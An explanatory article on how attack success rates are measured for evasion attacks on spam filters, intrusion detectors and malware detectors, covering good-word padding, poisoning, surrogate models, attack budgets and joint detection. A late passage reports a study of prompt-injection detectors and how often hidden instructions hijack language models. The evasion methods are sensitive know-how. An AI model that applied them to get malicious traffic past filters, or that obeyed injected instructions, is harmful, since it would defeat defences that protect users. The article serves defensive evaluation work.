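# Attack success rate for evasion attacks on spam and intrusion filters, and how attackers who abstain change it

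## Spam filters, intrusion detectors and the attackers who try to pass them

Attack success rate is the fraction of attacks that a security filter fails to detect. Researchers report it for spam filters, which separate unwanted bulk email from legitimate mail, and for intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when a connection resembles an attempted break-in. Attackers profit from the mistakes of both kinds of filter and will change their messages or traffic to cause more of them. A filter that catches nearly all of last month's spam may catch much less of next month's, because the senders have had time to find out what got through.

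### From a message to a label

Early intrusion detectors used rules that experts wrote by hand. Such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). A learned filter derives its rule from examples already labeled malicious or harmless.

Software first turns each message or connection into a list of numbers, its features. Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, describes each email by 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words and symbols and the lengths of runs of capital letters. For network traffic, Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, used 14 features of each connection, including its duration and the number of bytes the source sent. Kyoto University had recorded the connections on a honeypot, a decoy system meant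 to attract attackers. The filter uses only these numbers, so two emails with identical features get the same label, however different they look to a human reader.

The filter then combines the features into a score. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter when they wrote:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

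P(spam) is the share of incoming mail that is spam, and P(Xᵢ | spam) is the probability that feature i has the value Xᵢ in a spam message. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This is false of real language, but it lets the filter give each word a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter labels a message spam when the total of these weights exceeds a threshold.

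A made-up example shows the sums. Suppose half of all mail is spam and, for brevity, only the words present in a message count. "Prize" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 8. "Click" occurs in 12% and 4%, so it multiplies them by 3. A message with both words has odds of 24 to 1, and a filter that blocks everything above 4 to 1 will block it. (The logarithms in the formula only turn this multiplication into addition.)

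Other learned filters compute their scores differently but still end by comparing the score with a threshold. A random forest, for instance, combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which classifies the message through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features.

### Errors and the operating point

Suppose a tester runs a filter on 1,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, with these invented results:

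| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (1,000) | 920 true positives | 80 false negatives |
| Legitimate (4,000) | 20 false positives | 3,980 true negatives |

A "positive" is a message that the filter flagged as malicious, so a false positive is a legitimate message in the spam folder, and a false negative is spam in the inbox. The filter caught 920 of the 1,000 spam messages, which gives a detection rate, or true positive rate, of 92% and a false negative rate of 8%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that were flagged, which is 20 out of 4,000, or 0.5%.

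On a network with a million connections a day, 100 of them malicious, an intrusion detector with a false positive rate of half a percent would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 real ones. That many false alarms would exhaust the people who have to read them.

Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the filter blocks nothing to the corner where it blocks everything. A filter that scored messages at random would trace the straight diagonal between them, and a good filter's curve lies well above it. A filter in use runs at one point on its curve, called the operating point, which consists of the chosen threshold and the resulting detection and false positive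 rates.

Owners of spam filters usually pick an operating point with few false positives, since losing a legitimate message is typically worse than receiving an unwanted one, as *Adversarial classification* (2018) points out. This choice also affects how easily attackers get through, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the operating point. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%, a high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabeling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, their filters were more vulnerable. This is expected, because fewer false positives require a higher threshold, so a spam message starts closer to passing and needs less disguise.

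### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes a malicious message, file or connection so that an already trained filter labels it harmless. The simplest way to do this with spam is to add words typical of legitimate mail. The message with "prize" and "click" has odds of 24 to 1 of being spam. If the spammer adds "meeting", which occurs in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, the odds are divided by 4. They fall to 6 to 1, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "attached", which occurs in 2% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail, divides the odds by 3. They are then 2 to 1, which is below the threshold, so the filter lets the message through with its offer unchanged.

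Lowd and Meek tried adding words to spam to get it past filters they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. The average dictionary word made a message look more like spam, because so much spam was already padded with random words. Words far more common in news articles or online discussion groups than in spam worked much better. With the best such list, an estimated 112 words would get the median blocked message past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 would get it past a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them by a different training method. Spammers who could send test messages to the filter and see the verdicts needed only 29 words for the naive Bayes filter and 9 for the maximum entropy filter.

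The nine-word result is striking because the maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. Accuracy on unmodified mail was a poor guide to resistance because the filter also gave large negative weights to many features, and a spammer who found the strongest of these words needed only a handful to get past it.

Intruders can do much the same with a mimicry attack, in which they shape malicious packets to match the statistics of legitimate network traffic. They have less freedom than a spammer with a word list because the packets must still carry a working exploit.

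The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens while a model is being trained, from evasion, which happens after it is deployed. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes a poisoning attacker who sends emails containing an entire English dictionary. The victim's organisation trains its filter on them as spam, so the filter learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such emails were enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless to most people. A good word attack pads emails in a similar way, but to get those emails past the filter rather than to change what it learns. Poisoning can also help later attacks get through, for example by teaching an intrusion detector to ignore a known exploit.

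Evasion tests keep the trained filter fixed, but real owners can retrain theirs. When Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on spam that contained the good words, the filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They call these experiments preliminary. The remedy works only if owners retrain faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)".

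### What the attacker knows and can spend

Yang and Chen distinguish attackers with complete knowledge, who have the trained model and can try out every change in private, from those with incomplete knowledge, who lack the model but can guess which features matter. They consider incomplete knowledge more common and associate complete knowledge mainly with insiders. NIST calls attacks at the two extremes of knowledge white-box and black-box, with grey-box attacks in between, and explains that testers study the white-box case to see how a system performs against the worst adversary.

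An attacker's incomplete knowledge of a filter protects it less than one might expect, because attackers can often submit inputs to the filter and see how it labels them. Some malware authors upload their programs to public scanning sites and keep altering them until no scanner flags them. A more systematic attacker builds a surrogate model, a private imitation of the filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The attacker collects some files, submits them to the real detector and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns. The attacker then looks for changes that fool the surrogate and submits the altered files to the real detector. With a surrogate trained on only 100 files, the basic form of this attack succeeded almost as often as it did with complete knowledge of the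 detector.

An attacker's copy of a filter can be inaccurate and still be useful, because the attacker only needs to know some region that the filter accepts. In *Security Theater*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) allowed an attacker 1,000 test queries against a detector built on a standard intrusion data set. The copy made from these queries classified only 55% of the original data correctly, yet 93% of the attacks it helped to select got past the detector. However, Sethi and colleagues generated these attacks directly as feature values and did not check that a working intrusion could produce them.

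The attack budget limits what the attacker may change or spend. Yang and Chen limited the number of features an attacker could alter. Against an ordinary random forest, attackers who could alter four of the 57 Spambase features succeeded 64% of the time, and those who could alter three of the 14 features in the Kyoto data succeeded 95% of the time. Biggio and colleagues limited the number of keywords an attacker could add to a PDF and ruled out deletions, which tend to corrupt the file. An attacker with complete knowledge of their simplest detectors nearly always evaded them with five to ten additions.

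The number of test messages an attacker can send to the filter may also be limited. Lowd and Meek needed about 62,000 test messages to find a 29-word list for naive Bayes, but only about 3,100 to find a 59-word list. They consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### The attack success rate

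In its simplest form the measure is a single division:

attack success rate = attacks the filter labels harmless / all attacks sent to the filter

Sethi and colleagues call the attack success rate the "effective attack rate" and point out that it is the filter's false negative rate on the attack samples. In the top row of the earlier table, the filter blocks 920 of 1,000 spam messages and passes 80. Suppose the spammer disguises all 1,000, and the filter now blocks 360 and passes 640. The false negative rate on the disguised messages is 64%, and so is the attack success rate, while the detection rate has dropped from 92% to 36%. Eighty of the messages would have passed without any disguise, and testers differ on whether to count those. If the spammer has a budget of zero and so can't change the messages, the attack success rate is the ordinary false negative rate of 8%.

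The spammer has not changed any legitimate mail, so the bottom row stays the same and the false positive rate is still 0.5%. The attack success rate alone therefore cannot show whether a filter is good, because a filter that blocked every message would score zero, the best possible result.

### Attackers who hold back

That example assumed that all 1,000 messages were sent, but a real attacker who expects to be caught may decide that the attempt is not worth making. Most research has left out abstention, the decision not to launch an available attack. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) objects that most papers on attacks and countermeasures disregard the cost of crafting an attack and assume that either all inputs are adversarial or none are. However, according to Sethi and colleagues, earlier studies of targeted evasion assume that an adversary stops when the necessary changes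 become too expensive. When attackers do hold back, the filter receives only the attacks whose senders thought they had a fair chance, so the fraction that pass is a poor guide to how many attacks the filter has discouraged.

Machine-learning researchers also say that a filter "abstains" when it declines to label an input because its score is inconclusive, a feature known as a reject option. SpamBayes, for example, scores each message from 0 to 1 and by default labels it legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. A commercial phishing detector that NIST describes passes its uncertain cases to human analysts. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, if the filter's decision boundary stays fixed, widening the band of undecided inputs reduces the share of manipulated inputs that the filter mislabels but always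 increases the share of ordinary inputs that it mislabels or leaves undecided.

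## Deciding which attacks count and what counts as success

The same test can give several attack success rates, depending on which attacks the tester counts and what the tester accepts as a success. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 messages. The filter passes 100 of them as they are, so the spammer disguises only the other 900, and 450 of those then pass. In 90 of the 450, however, the disguise has ruined the message, for instance by breaking the link to the spammer's shop. These invented results support four different rates:

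| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised messages that pass, out of those the filter caught undisguised | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| All messages that pass, out of all messages | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Disguised messages that pass and still work, out of those the filter caught undisguised | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| All messages that pass and still work, out of all messages | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |

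Each of these rates is valid. The 50% measures how often the disguise gets spam past the filter, while the 46% measures how much working spam reaches people's inboxes, which is probably what the filter's owner cares about. A tester who publishes the underlying counts (1,000, 100, 450 and 90) lets readers calculate the rate they need. All four rates assume that the spammer sends everything, and a spammer who holds some messages back changes the denominators again.

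### Attacks that already pass

The 50% and the 55% differ only because of the 100 messages that needed no disguise. If m is the share of attacks that the filter misses before anyone alters them, and r is the success rate among the attacks it caught, then:

success rate over all attacks = m + (1 − m) × r

With m at 10% and r at 50%, this gives 55%. The two rates are close when the filter misses few undisguised attacks. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) scored one attack both ways in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*. Their classifier, which looks up stored binary patterns instead of computing with learned weights, recognised handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy. The attack's success rate was 62.0% when images the classifier had already got wrong counted as successes, and 60.2% without them. But if a filter missed 40% of undisguised attacks, an r of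 50% would become 70%.

The formula assumes that attackers don't alter attacks that already pass the filter. Some testers alter every attack, which can cause the filter to catch some that would otherwise have passed. Lowd and Meek's random dictionary words could easily have had that effect, because they made spam look more like spam.

Recent papers use both denominators. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by every file submitted to the classifier, and *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) divides by all the malware in the test set. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks that insert dummy functions into Windows malware, divides only by the malware the detector caught before the attack. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) mainly reports the detection rate under attack, which is 100% minus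 the success rate over all malicious packets.

Leaving out the attacks that already pass can make a nearly useless detector hard to recognise. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested detectors that treat a network as a graph, with machines as points and the interactions between them as edges. The attacker hides a suspicious edge by adding innocent-looking interactions around it. Zhao and Hassan ran the attack only on edges that the detector had flagged, since "an edge already missed cannot be evaded". In four of their 12 combinations of detector and data set, the detector flagged no attack edges. The success rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and a reader who took it for zero would think the detector was robust when it had missed every attack edge.

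In another combination, the detector flagged three of 119 attack edges, and the attacker hid all three. The success rate was 100%, but the share of attack edges that went undetected rose only from 97% to 100%. The attack on a different detector, Argus, also had a 100% success rate on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the attacker hid all 352 edges that Argus had flagged. The success rate doesn't show that the second attack did much more damage, so it should be reported with the number of attack edges flagged beforehand.

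Counting only flagged attacks also means that each detector is tested on a different set of attacks. On the Los Alamos records, the three detectors that Zhao and Hassan attacked had flagged 352, 371 and 407 edges. A detector that catches only the most blatant attacks may look more robust than one that also catches subtle attacks, because subtle attacks are probably easier to hide.

The success rate also depends on whether edges or campaigns are counted. An edge is a single interaction, while an intruder's campaign usually consists of many. Zhao and Hassan count a campaign as detected if the detector flags at least one event in it. If a campaign has ten flagged edges and the intruder hides nine, the success rate per edge is 90%, but the campaign is still detected.

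### Which mistakes count

Altering traffic can cause errors other than missed attacks, such as harmless connections being labelled as attacks. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested large language models that read a description of a network connection and name its type. Li reports one success rate over all traffic, which counts these false alarms, and another over attack traffic alone. Both exclude inputs that the model misclassified before alteration. On the HIKARI-2021 data set, the average rate was 31% over all traffic and 57% over attack traffic. On CIC-IDS-2018, the figures were 69% and 78%. The attack-only rate was higher on all five data sets, so the overall rate understates how often intruders get through.

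*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection on vehicles' internal networks, also uses "attack success rate" for both false alarms and missed attacks, though it gives separate figures for harmless and malicious messages. An attacker may well want to cause false alarms, but that is a different aim from evasion, and readers can learn little about either from a single figure that covers both.

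Even the attack-only rate that Li reports counts more than evasions. The models assign one of several labels, such as normal, denial of service or probe, and any wrong label counts as a success. A denial-of-service attack labeled as a probe therefore counts, even though the connection would still raise an alarm. Coutinho and colleagues avoid this in their intrusion tests by counting only malicious traffic that the classifier labels normal.

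Some attackers need the filter to assign one particular label. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies people who disguise blocked internet traffic to get it past a censor. The censor lets through only certain applications, so the traffic has to resemble a specific allowed one. In a network environment from which the paper's method had no prior traffic, it achieved the chosen label 48% of the time and any wrong label more than 63% of the time. For a spam filter with only two labels, the two rates would be the same.

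### Attacks that still work

Disguising an attack to get it past the filter may also stop the attack from working. The risk is greatest when testers alter the list of features directly and never build a real message or connection from it. Li lets the attacker change only features that the sender controls, such as the number of bytes sent, but does not check that the altered connection would still do any harm. Altered packet counts can also come out as fractions, which is impossible in a real connection. In a check on one data set, rounding them to whole numbers made no measurable difference at the smallest attack budget but cut the success rate by 22 to 26% at the larger ones.

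*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a similar estimate of how much invalid traffic inflates the rate. The study altered traffic with two standard attack methods, which follow the slope of a model's error to find damaging changes, and then repaired the traffic to make it valid. At one fixed budget, the repair lowered the success rate by 12.2 percentage points for the first method and 15.8 for the second. A careful attacker would probably lose less than this by keeping traffic valid. The repair undid some of the changes found by an unrestricted search, and an attacker who searched only among valid changes might find better ones.

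The more direct check is to run the altered attack. *PhantomCall* altered actual program files, ran a sample of the successful ones in a sandbox (an isolated machine for watching dangerous software), and recorded the sequence of requests each program made to Windows. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each original twice and used the differences between those runs to set a limit on how much the altered version could differ from the original. Across the detectors and thresholds they tested, 86 to 97% of the sampled files stayed within the limit. Of 1,706 files, 147 failed: 64 behaved too differently, and 83 made fewer than 20 requests even though their originals had made more.

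Multiplying the share of altered files that evade the detector by the share that still work gives a rough success rate for working attacks. Against one detector in *PhantomCall*, at its stricter threshold, every altered file passed and 86% of those sampled still behaved like the original, so the rate for working attacks is about 86% instead of 100%. The estimate is rough because the researchers could test only malware that was active enough in the sandbox to compare.

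A tester can also remove broken attacks from the denominator and measure how often a *working* disguised attack gets through. This requires checking whether the blocked attacks still worked, as well as the ones that got through. In the spam example, 360 disguised messages pass and still work. If the disguise broke none of the 450 blocked messages, there are 810 working messages and the rate is 44%. If it broke 180 of them, there are 630 working messages and the rate is 57%. The rate is higher in the second case because the disguise broke more messages, even though no more spam reached an inbox. A rate over working attacks should therefore be reported with the share of attacks that were broken.

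Biswas studied a case where working and broken attacks can be compared on both sides of the filter. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document in order to hijack a language model that reads it. In this study "attack success rate" means the share of injections that the language model obeys, whether or not the detector catches them. Nobody had disguised the injections to fool these particular detectors, so the share they missed is an ordinary false negative rate. Biswas also ran the injections on two language models. The results for the larger one were:

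| Detector | Share of all injections missed | Missed injections that work | Caught injections that work | Missed and working, out of all injections | Missed, out of working injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68% | 38% | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 56% | 44% | 37% | 25% | 60% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 95% | 42% | 27% | 40% | 97% |

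The missed injections worked about as often as the caught ones, so there is no sign that the detectors missed mainly ineffective ones. The evidence is thin for the smallest detector, which caught only 11 of the 210 injections.

The first detector's 26% looks much better than its 64% because the language model ignored most of the injections anyway. The 64% is the fairer measure of the detector itself, since it is the share of dangerous injections that got past. It is close to the plain miss rate of 68% because missed and caught attacks worked about equally often. Testers of disguised attacks can't assume the two rates will be close. The edits that get an attack past the filter may also stop it from working, in which case the attacks that pass would work less often than those the filter catches.

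### Passing several detectors at once

Many systems apply more than one check, and an attacker who fools the first gains nothing if the second raises the alarm. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, objected that earlier work on image classifiers had measured separately how often attacks changed the classifier's answer and how often a detector caught them. They proposed a "joint success rate", which counts an attack as successful only if it both changes the answer and escapes detection.

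The share of attacks that pass both checks cannbe calculated from the share that pass each one. Suppose that 450 of 900 disguised messages pass the spam filter and 540 of the same 900 pass a second check on the sender's behaviour. If the two checks were independent, 30% of the messages would pass both. But the actual share could be as high as 50%, if every message that passes the filter also passes the second check, or as low as 10%, if as few messages as possible pass both. The tester therefore has to record both results for each message.

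Malinin and Gales report the joint rate at the threshold where it equals the share of genuine inputs that the detector wrongly rejects (the false positive rate). This gives a single number for comparing methods, but the threshold depends on the attacks in the test. A filter's owner must choose a threshold before the attacks arrive, so the joint rate at a fixed false positive rate is more useful in practice.

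A change that helps a file evade one detector can make another more likely to flag it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) combines a malware classifier with a drift detector, which picks out files unlike those the classifier learned from. In most of the experiments, human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files in a month's intake, or about 8% of the month's files for one data set. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file harmless and the file is not among those 500.

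On that data set, raising the limit on how much each feature could change from a quarter of its range to the whole range increased the success rate against the classifier alone from 78% to 100%. With a drift detector called CADE in place, the joint success rate could fall when already large changes were made larger. Large changes moved the files well past the classifier's boundary, but also made them unlike anything in the training data. Someone who tested only the classifier would have concluded that attackers should always make the largest changes they can.

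The joint rate in this study depends on how many files the analysts can inspect. The test compares each altered file on its own with the 500th most unusual file of the month. An attacker who sent thousands of altered files at once could give the analysts more suspicious files than they have time to inspect, and some of the attacks that the test counts as failures would then get through.

### Unsure verdicts and quarantined mail

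Some filters have a third verdict, such as "unsure" in SpamBayes, and evaluators must decide whether it counts as a catch or a miss. Suppose that in the spam example, the filter blocked 315 of the 450 disguised messages that did not pass and marked the other 135 as unsure. The success rate is 50% if unsure verdicts count as catches and 65% if they count as misses.

An attack's success is best judged by what happens to the message next. Email services may delete a suspicious message, quarantine it, move it to the Junk folder or deliver it with a warning. In *Why testing email security is more complicated than you think*, SE Labs, a company that tests security products, gives a service more credit for blocking a malicious message completely than for sending it to Junk or adding "Phishing attempt:" to the subject line. SE Labs also distinguishes between quarantines that users can open and those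 that only an administrator can, because an administrator-only quarantine keeps users from restoring a bad email by mistake, as its *Email security a beginners guide* points out.

By this reasoning, a message delivered with a warning is a success for the attacker, since the recipient can still click on the link. A message in an administrator-only quarantine is a failure, at least until the administrator releases it. Junk folders and user quarantines fall in between, because only some people look through them. A tester without data on how often users open these messages can report two rates, one counting them as successes and the other as failures, as with the 50% and 65% above.

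The tester's rule for counting unsure verdicts should also apply to legitimate mail. If unsure verdicts count as catches for spam but not as errors for legitimate messages, a filter that marks every message unsure would have an attack success rate of zero and no false positives, even though its users would have to sort all their mail by hand.

A language model used as a filter may answer with text that matches none of the allowed labels. Li treats such an answer as a misclassification, so an altered attack that produces one counts as a success. That is right if the system lets a connection through when it cannot match the answer to a label, but if the system blocks the connection or alerts someone, the attack has failed.

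### Why the loss of accuracy is a poor substitute

Some tests report how far the filter's accuracy falls under attack. Accuracy is the share of all inputs, malicious and harmless, that get the right label, so it depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 connections are malicious, and a detector catches 90 of them and mislabels none of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99.9%. If an intruder then disguises those 90 and they all pass, the detector catches no attacks, but its accuracy falls only to 99.0%.

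Accuracy can even improve while most attacks get through. Coutinho and colleagues altered both the malicious and the normal traffic in three intrusion data sets, using one attack method and two kinds of random noise. For one family of classifiers on the CICIDS data, where the task was to name the type of traffic, average accuracy rose by 17.76 percentage points to 77%. Yet the classifiers labelled 88% of the malicious traffic as normal. (The 88% includes attacks that they would have missed anyway, so it does not show how much the alterations contributed.)

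A detector's accuracy can rise even as it catches fewer attacks. Suppose it sees 800 normal connections and 200 malicious ones, and correctly classifies 500 of the normal and 150 of the malicious, for an accuracy of 65%. Alterations that make every connection look more normal might raise the number of normal connections it classifies correctly to 760 and lower the number of malicious ones to 30. Accuracy would then rise to 79%, while the number of attacks caught would fall by four-fifths.

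Ranking two filters by their loss of accuracy can also put them in the wrong order. In the same experiments, the attack method reduced the accuracy of one family of classifiers by 36 percentage points on average and that of the other by only 25. But the second family let through 52% of the malicious traffic, compared with 48% for the first.

When nearly all the traffic in a data set is malicious, the distortion is in the opposite direction. When one family only had to tell malicious from normal traffic in the Bot-IoT data, it was still 93% accurate after the alterations and missed 7% of attacks. The two figures add up to 100% because there was almost no normal traffic to misclassify. A detector that flagged every connection would have scored better on both, so Coutinho and colleagues report the false alarm rate separately from the attack success rate.

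## Running the attacks: knowledge, budget, realism and repeated tries

An attack success rate depends on both the filter and the attacker. In one early test, a spam filter passed 94% of the attacks when the simulated spammer padded the message with common English words, but none when the padding was random words from a dictionary. A tester therefore has to choose what kind of attacker to simulate, and readers need to know that choice to use the rate.

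### Holding out the malicious inputs

The test needs malicious messages or connections that the filter did not see in training. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added 100 random words from a list of common English words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover, and repeated this 1,000 times with different words. The SpamBayes filter labelled 943 of the copies legitimate. After they added the original advertisement to its training data, the number fell to 735. A tester who disguises messages from the training set will probably report too low an attack success rate.

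The labels of the held-out messages also need checking. Wittel and Wu found many legitimate messages in SpamArchive, a public collection of supposed spam. If a filter correctly passes one of these, a tester who trusts the archive would count it as a successful attack.

The test should start from many different originals. Wittel and Wu made all 1,000 copies from one advertisement, so their figure of 943 applies to how SpamBayes handles that advertisement. Another advertisement might need more or less padding.

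If the simulated attacker trains a surrogate model, the surrogate should be trained on separate data from the detector. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* simulated an outsider by splitting recordings of a car's internal network traffic in two, then training the detector on one part and the outsider's surrogate on the other. This still favors the attacker, because a real outsider would probably have to record a different car.

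### What the attacker knows

The researchers in the automotive study gave their attackers three levels of knowledge and tested three attack methods against six detectors. Two of the methods, Decay BIM and L2 BIM, take repeated small steps that lower the detector's anomaly score. The third, DeepFool, estimates where the detector's boundary lies and tries to step just across it. On average, the detection rate fell by this many percentage points:

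| Attack method | Attacker has the detector | Attacker has only its training data | Attacker has only similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay BIM | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| L2 BIM | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Having the detector itself made a large difference. Having its training data was no better overall than having similar data.

The attacker that Biggio and colleagues simulated did almost as well with a surrogate as with the real PDF detector, but it knew which features and type of model the detector used and could have the real detector label 100 files. The attackers in the automotive study got no verdicts from the target, and their surrogates usually had a different design. Both studies describe an attacker with partial knowledge, yet the automotive study suggests that secrecy protects a detector, while the PDF study suggests that it hardly helps. A tester should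 therefore list what the attacker knows about the filter's features, training data and type of model, and any verdicts or scores it gets from the filter.

Real spammers get some unintended feedback. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) mentions non-delivery reports and mail-server errors, from which a spammer can learn at most whether a message got through. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes its attacks as black-box, but the attacker can obtain a numerical spam score for each word, which is far more than most mail services reveal.

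### Choosing the attack method

A low success rate can mean that the filter is robust or that the attack was weak. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by padding it with common words, but CRM114, the other filter they tested, caught every padded copy. Virus Bulletin reports that common words also failed against Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, although spam padded with better-chosen words got past it. Nobody chose words specifically for CRM114, so the attack's zero success rate is weak evidence that the filter could resist a better-informed spammer.

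In an extreme case from the automotive study, the intruder sends false readings of the engine's speed. All six detectors caught every such packet before the researchers disguised them, and they still caught every packet disguised with Decay BIM or L2 BIM. DeepFool got 85% of the packets past the simplest detector. A tester who had tried only Decay BIM and L2 BIM would have reported a success rate of zero.

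DeepFool could fail too. When the researchers ran it directly on Long GRU, a detector that predicts each packet from the 39 before it, only 1.5% of the false readings got past. When they ran it on the simplest detector and sent the results to Long GRU, 84.5% got past. An attacker who has Long GRU can also build the simpler detector and use it as a surrogate, so the success rate with full knowledge is at least 84.5%. If an attacker with less knowledge does better in a test, the better-informed attacker's search has failed.

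Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by calculating how each possible addition to a file would change the detector's score, then making the additions that lowered it fastest. This worked well against support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Against neural networks, the search stopped after a few steps on most files, which made the networks seem much more robust at first. Biggio and colleagues traced the failure to the networks' scores, which hardly changed with small additions when a file was far from the boundary between malicious and legitimate files, so the search had no direction to follow.

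The researchers then changed the attack so that it also tried to make the file resemble known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and the attack succeeded against the networks far more often. The same change made the attack less successful against the simplest support vector machines, because the search took a less direct route. Using only one version of the attack would have made one type of detector look better than it was.

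The solution is to run several attacks and count an input as evaded if any of them works. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 100 blocked messages. The first gets 50 through and the second 40, including 30 that also passed with the first:

| How the tester combines the results | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the two attacks | 45% |
| Better attack overall | 50% |
| Better attack for each message | 60% |

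The average describes a spammer who picks one of the two attacks at random. A spammer with a copy of the filter can try both attacks in private and send whichever version passes, so the 60% is the right figure. A spammer without a copy may have to send both versions to find out which one passes, and the 60% is then a success rate within two tries.

The candidates should also include the unaltered input. In the automotive study, the simplest detector caught none of the copies of genuine packets that an intruder injected into the traffic. Disguising these copies allowed the detector to catch up to 7% of them.

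Hotoğlu, Sen and Can tested six deep-learning spam filters on three email collections, and their results show how much the choice of attack matters for modern filters. One filter was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order. Its accuracy on emails from the Enron collection was 98.6% before any attack. Replacing some words with a marker for an unknown word cut this to 55.4%, while replacing words with antonyms left it at 98.2%. The filter's average accuracy over eight attacks on words and characters was 78.8%, which greatly overstates its accuracy against a spammer who can pick the most effective of the eight.

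The choice of words mattered as much as what the attacker did to them. Accuracy was 55.4% when the attacker replaced the words that the LSTM scored as most typical of spam. When the words were chosen in two other ways, the same replacement left accuracy at 82.5% and 86.7%.

Testing with a single attack can also rank filters wrongly. When the attacker used unknown-word markers, a filter based on a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, had an accuracy of 88.8%. A filter with an attention layer, which gives some words more weight than others, had 76.3%. When the attacker inserted extra characters into words instead, the attention filter was more accurate, with 79.9% against 77.1%. The two filters are about equal if each is judged by its lower accuracy.

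These figures are hard to convert into attack success rates. Hotoğlu and colleagues altered both spam and legitimate emails, and the accuracy covers both, but a spammer can alter only the spam. They also say that spam passed as legitimate once it had lost its typical words, but their tables list these errors as false positives, which usually means legitimate mail that a filter blocks. The study is better evidence that results vary between attacks than of how much spam would get through.

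### Setting the budget

The budget should be in units that matter to the attacker, such as words added to an email. For network traffic, testers often scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and limit how far each may move. This is convenient, but moving by a tenth of the range may be trivial for one feature and impossible for another.

Attacks are comparable only at the same budget. The automotive study set no common limit on the size of the changes and let each method alter an attack for up to 50 steps. When the attacker had full knowledge, DeepFool changed the most altered field in each packet by 17% of its range on average, compared with 2% for Decay BIM. DeepFool's better results therefore come partly from making larger changes.

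A tester also has to decide whether the attacker stops as soon as the filter is fooled or uses the whole budget. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker continue, because the filter's owner can adjust the threshold slightly to catch an input that has only just crossed the boundary. The extra changes also help an attacker who relies on a surrogate, since the real filter's boundary may lie further away than the surrogate's.

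Queries need their own limit, because an attacker can often use more queries to make fewer changes. Lowd and Meek, for example, used more test messages to find a shorter list of good words. A limit on added words alone would treat a spammer who sends 3,000 test messages the same as one who sends 60,000.

### Checking that altered inputs are possible

An unrestricted search can produce connections that could never occur. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* gives rules for valid connection records. For example, a duration cannot be negative, a maximum cannot be smaller than the corresponding average, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have markers that only TCP uses.

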